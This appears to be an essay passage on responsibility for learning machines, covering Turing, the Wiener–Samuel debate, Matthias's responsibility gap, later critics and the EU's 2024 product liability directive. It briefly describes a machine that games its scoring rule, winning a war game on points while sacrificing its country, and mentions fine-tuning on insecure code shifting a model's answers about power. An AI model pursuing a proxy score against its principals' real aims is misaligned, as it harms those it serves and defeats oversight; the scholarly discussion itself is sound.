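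In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing took her objection to mean that a machine can never surprise anyone. He answered that machines often surprised him, because he had not worked out everything that would follow from his instructions. Delacroix finds this reply too quick, because people constantly fail to anticipate things, and most of these surprises leave their understanding of the world unchanged.

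Later in the same paper, Turing proposed building a simple machine and teaching it as one teaches a child. He expected that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. Engineers who train large networks today are in roughly the same position.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, rejected the popular form of Lovelace's view outright. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations. His example was the checkers programs at IBM, where Arthur Samuel worked. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, he wrote, these programs could clearly beat the people who had programmed them. People who had played against them found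 originality in their tactics and "even in the detailed weighting of their strategy". Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines do not fully control them, although people had supplied the list of factors the programs could use.

Most of Wiener's worries would apply to a machine that had learned nothing. He allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built, but he worried that they might understand it too late. If a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises output, its owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients' muscles work but they fall because they can no longer sense their body's position. People may likewise have a switch that stops a machine but lack the information they need to decide when to use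 it.

Wiener also worried about how a machine's success would be scored. He expected that armies might train machines on war games, since nobody could collect enough experience of nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country.

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who believes otherwise must believe in magic or hold that human will is an illusion too.

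Samuel had not put in the weights that his program learned, so he must have counted whatever follows from the rules and the games as "put in". In that sense, someone who writes down the axioms of geometry has put in every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet. Samuel could be right about this without knowing what his program would do next.

The two men seem to have agreed about how the checkers program worked. Wiener denied that its maker fully controlled it. Samuel denied that it had a will of its own, but a machine can lack a will and still do things that its maker cannot foresee in time. Samuel did not come to share Wiener's concern. Commenting years later in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* on one of Wiener's more optimistic papers, he wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation" and feared that recent developments would have made the obsession worse.

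Samuel's account of intentions worked well for checkers, where he had fixed the term that defined the program's goal. The account fits language models less well. Their makers choose a reward, but much of the models' behaviour comes from text written by people who had no part in the project and no common purpose.

### From lost control to a responsibility gap

Matthias argued that the makers of learning machines lose control over them, and that nobody can fairly be blamed for what they cannot control. His argument does not depend on the machines having a will. On the view he adopts, a person is responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary products, the manufacturer passes control to the user through the operating instructions. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle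 explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because no one expects candles to explode.

A learning machine upsets this arrangement, and Matthias gives four cases.

- A Mars vehicle stores pictures of the ground with notes on how easy each stretch was to cross. It uses these to choose a route and falls into a hole. The operator gave no such command, and the programmer's method was sound.
- A lift that has adapted to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost.
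- A program for diagnosing lung cancer in places without a specialist tells a healthy patient that they have the disease.
- A robot dog discovers that it saves battery power by galloping, then runs into a small child and injures him.

Matthias thinks it would be unjust in each case to hold the manufacturer, programmer or user responsible. He calls this the responsibility gap. Society can't close the gap by giving up such machines, because it needs them for tasks too complex for simpler programs. A human supervisor often can't close it either, because the machine works too fast or has information the supervisor lacks.

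Matthias infers that people who can't control a particular action aren't responsible for the harm it causes, which is doubtful. Lift makers can't predict which passenger will have to wait, but they can know how often long waits occur. Matthias dismisses such knowledge, saying that a figure such as 97 per cent of lifts working within 1 per cent of their best performance is no guarantee against errors. Yet a maker who has sold 1,000 lifts would know from this figure that about 30 do worse. That is enough to ask whether the risk is reasonable and whether buyers should hear about it. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without an adequate warning, but he treats this as a separate issue, though it may be the one that matters to most people who suffer harm.

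The cancer program is a poor example of lost control. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. They could not foresee which healthy patient it would misdiagnose, but they had chosen the kind of mistake it would mostly make.

### Blame, warning and release

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that the designers who gave the robot dog the aim of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have given it the aim of avoiding obstacles. In their view, deploying a robot that can hurt people is a human act, and the people who do it are responsible for the consequences.

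This is convincing for a robot dog, since anyone can imagine it running into a child, but less so for harms that nobody had thought of. Before 2025, few developers would have expected fine-tuning on insecure code to change a model's answers about power and society. Even then, a company controls whether it releases a model it can't fully predict.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think both sides use "responsibility" too loosely. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can be missing.

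| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | A crash with an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their actions to others | A doctor who can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's AI |
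| Active responsibility | People who know it is their duty to prevent harm, and who can and want to do so | Engineers who consider only the technical benefits |

The gap Matthias described is one of culpability, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that learning machines created it. Large bureaucracies and companies already cause harm that no single member could have foreseen or prevented, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Automation increases the number of parties that may have contributed to a car crash, which can include the driver, the car maker, the suppliers of its software, other drivers whose trips provided data, and the agencies that license drivers and regulate traffic. Learned weights make the problem worse because they are hard to explain and may keep changing, but an office with no computers can produce the same kind of gap.

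Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also reject the view that the problem is not new and needs no new answer. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. They argue that society can accept such accidents if engineers make the risk as low as is technically feasible and spread it fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for a system whose behaviour emerges from training, and that this standard would leave too much to the engineers. They point out that courts judging medical negligence have been moving away from relying only on what doctors consider good practice.

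Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's most useful point against the argument from unset weights is that people can be to blame without being able to explain the machine. Sometimes it is enough that they knew they couldn't predict what it would do. A military commander who uses a weapon he knows is unpredictable may be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. The same goes for a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore consider explainable AI neither necessary nor sufficient for establishing blame. An explanation that a few experts produce months after an accident won't show that anyone could have prevented it.

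Santoni de Sio and Mecacci prefer to design for tracking and tracing from the beginning, so that the people around a system understand its limits and know what they have to prevent. Who plays these roles doesn't depend on who or what set the weights, but an organisation must appoint somebody with enough knowledge and authority. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci left the details to later work.

Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, suspect that talk of mysterious machines helps their makers avoid responsibility. If nobody can understand a system, its makers can respond to any harm by saying they could not have known. Campolo and Crawford call it "enchanted determinism" when someone describes deep learning as magical and beyond present science, yet trusts it to reveal fixed truths about people. Their examples include Stuart Russell calling the success of deep networks "still a kind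 of magic" and reporters crediting AlphaGo with genius.

One of Campolo and Crawford's cases is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, which claimed that a network could detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. It reported accuracies of 81 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women, compared with 61 and 54 per cent for human judges. Wang and Kosinski suggested that faces contain more information than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford point to the people behind these results. The researchers took the photographs from a dating website, used only white faces and two genders, and hired online workers to check the data. An existing network turned each face into 4,096 numbers, and an ordinary logistic regression used those numbers to classify the faces. The high scores don't show which features the program relied on, or whether anyone should build such a program.

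Campolo and Crawford work from quotations and case studies, so they show how this language could serve as an excuse but not how often it has succeeded as one. They also acknowledge that some of the mystery is real. Engineers may truthfully say that they don't know why a network gave a particular answer. Saying that they couldn't have known it would give such answers is a different claim, and someone can usually check it by asking what they tested.

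### Liability for products that go on learning

The European Union's 2024 product liability directive (Directive 2024/2853) addresses part of Matthias's problem by making manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. The directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must take into account how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the directive's explanatory text, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Matthias's lift maker could therefore not escape liability merely by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings.

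Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software still under their control, and a manufacturer who can supply updates counts as having control. The directive's explanatory text expressly includes machine-learning algorithms in this rule. This is a much weaker sense of "control" than Matthias's. He meant the power to predict and determine a particular action, while under the directive it is enough that the manufacturer can still change the product. In Tan's terms, the directive attaches liability to revision authority.

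One defence comes closer to Matthias's reasoning. A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The test is what science could have found, so the manufacturer's own failure to foresee the problem isn't enough. Member states may limit this defence, and courts have yet to decide how it applies to a network whose makers can test its behaviour but can't explain its weights.

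Matthias's cases would have different outcomes under the directive. The family of the injured child could claim if the robot dog was defective. The patient with the false diagnosis could claim for psychological harm if it was medically recognised, but would have to show that the program was less safe than people are entitled to expect. That may be hard if its makers had openly accepted more false alarms to avoid missed cancers. The executive could claim nothing for the missed meeting, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. A space agency could not claim for its Mars vehicle, because only natural persons have rights under the directive.

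Compensation also does not address most of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's concerns. They warned against relying on new liability rules alone, since a rich company may simply pay, and the rules apply only after provable harm. A family can receive damages for their child's injury without learning why the dog galloped, and even if nobody at the company had the job of finding out beforehand.
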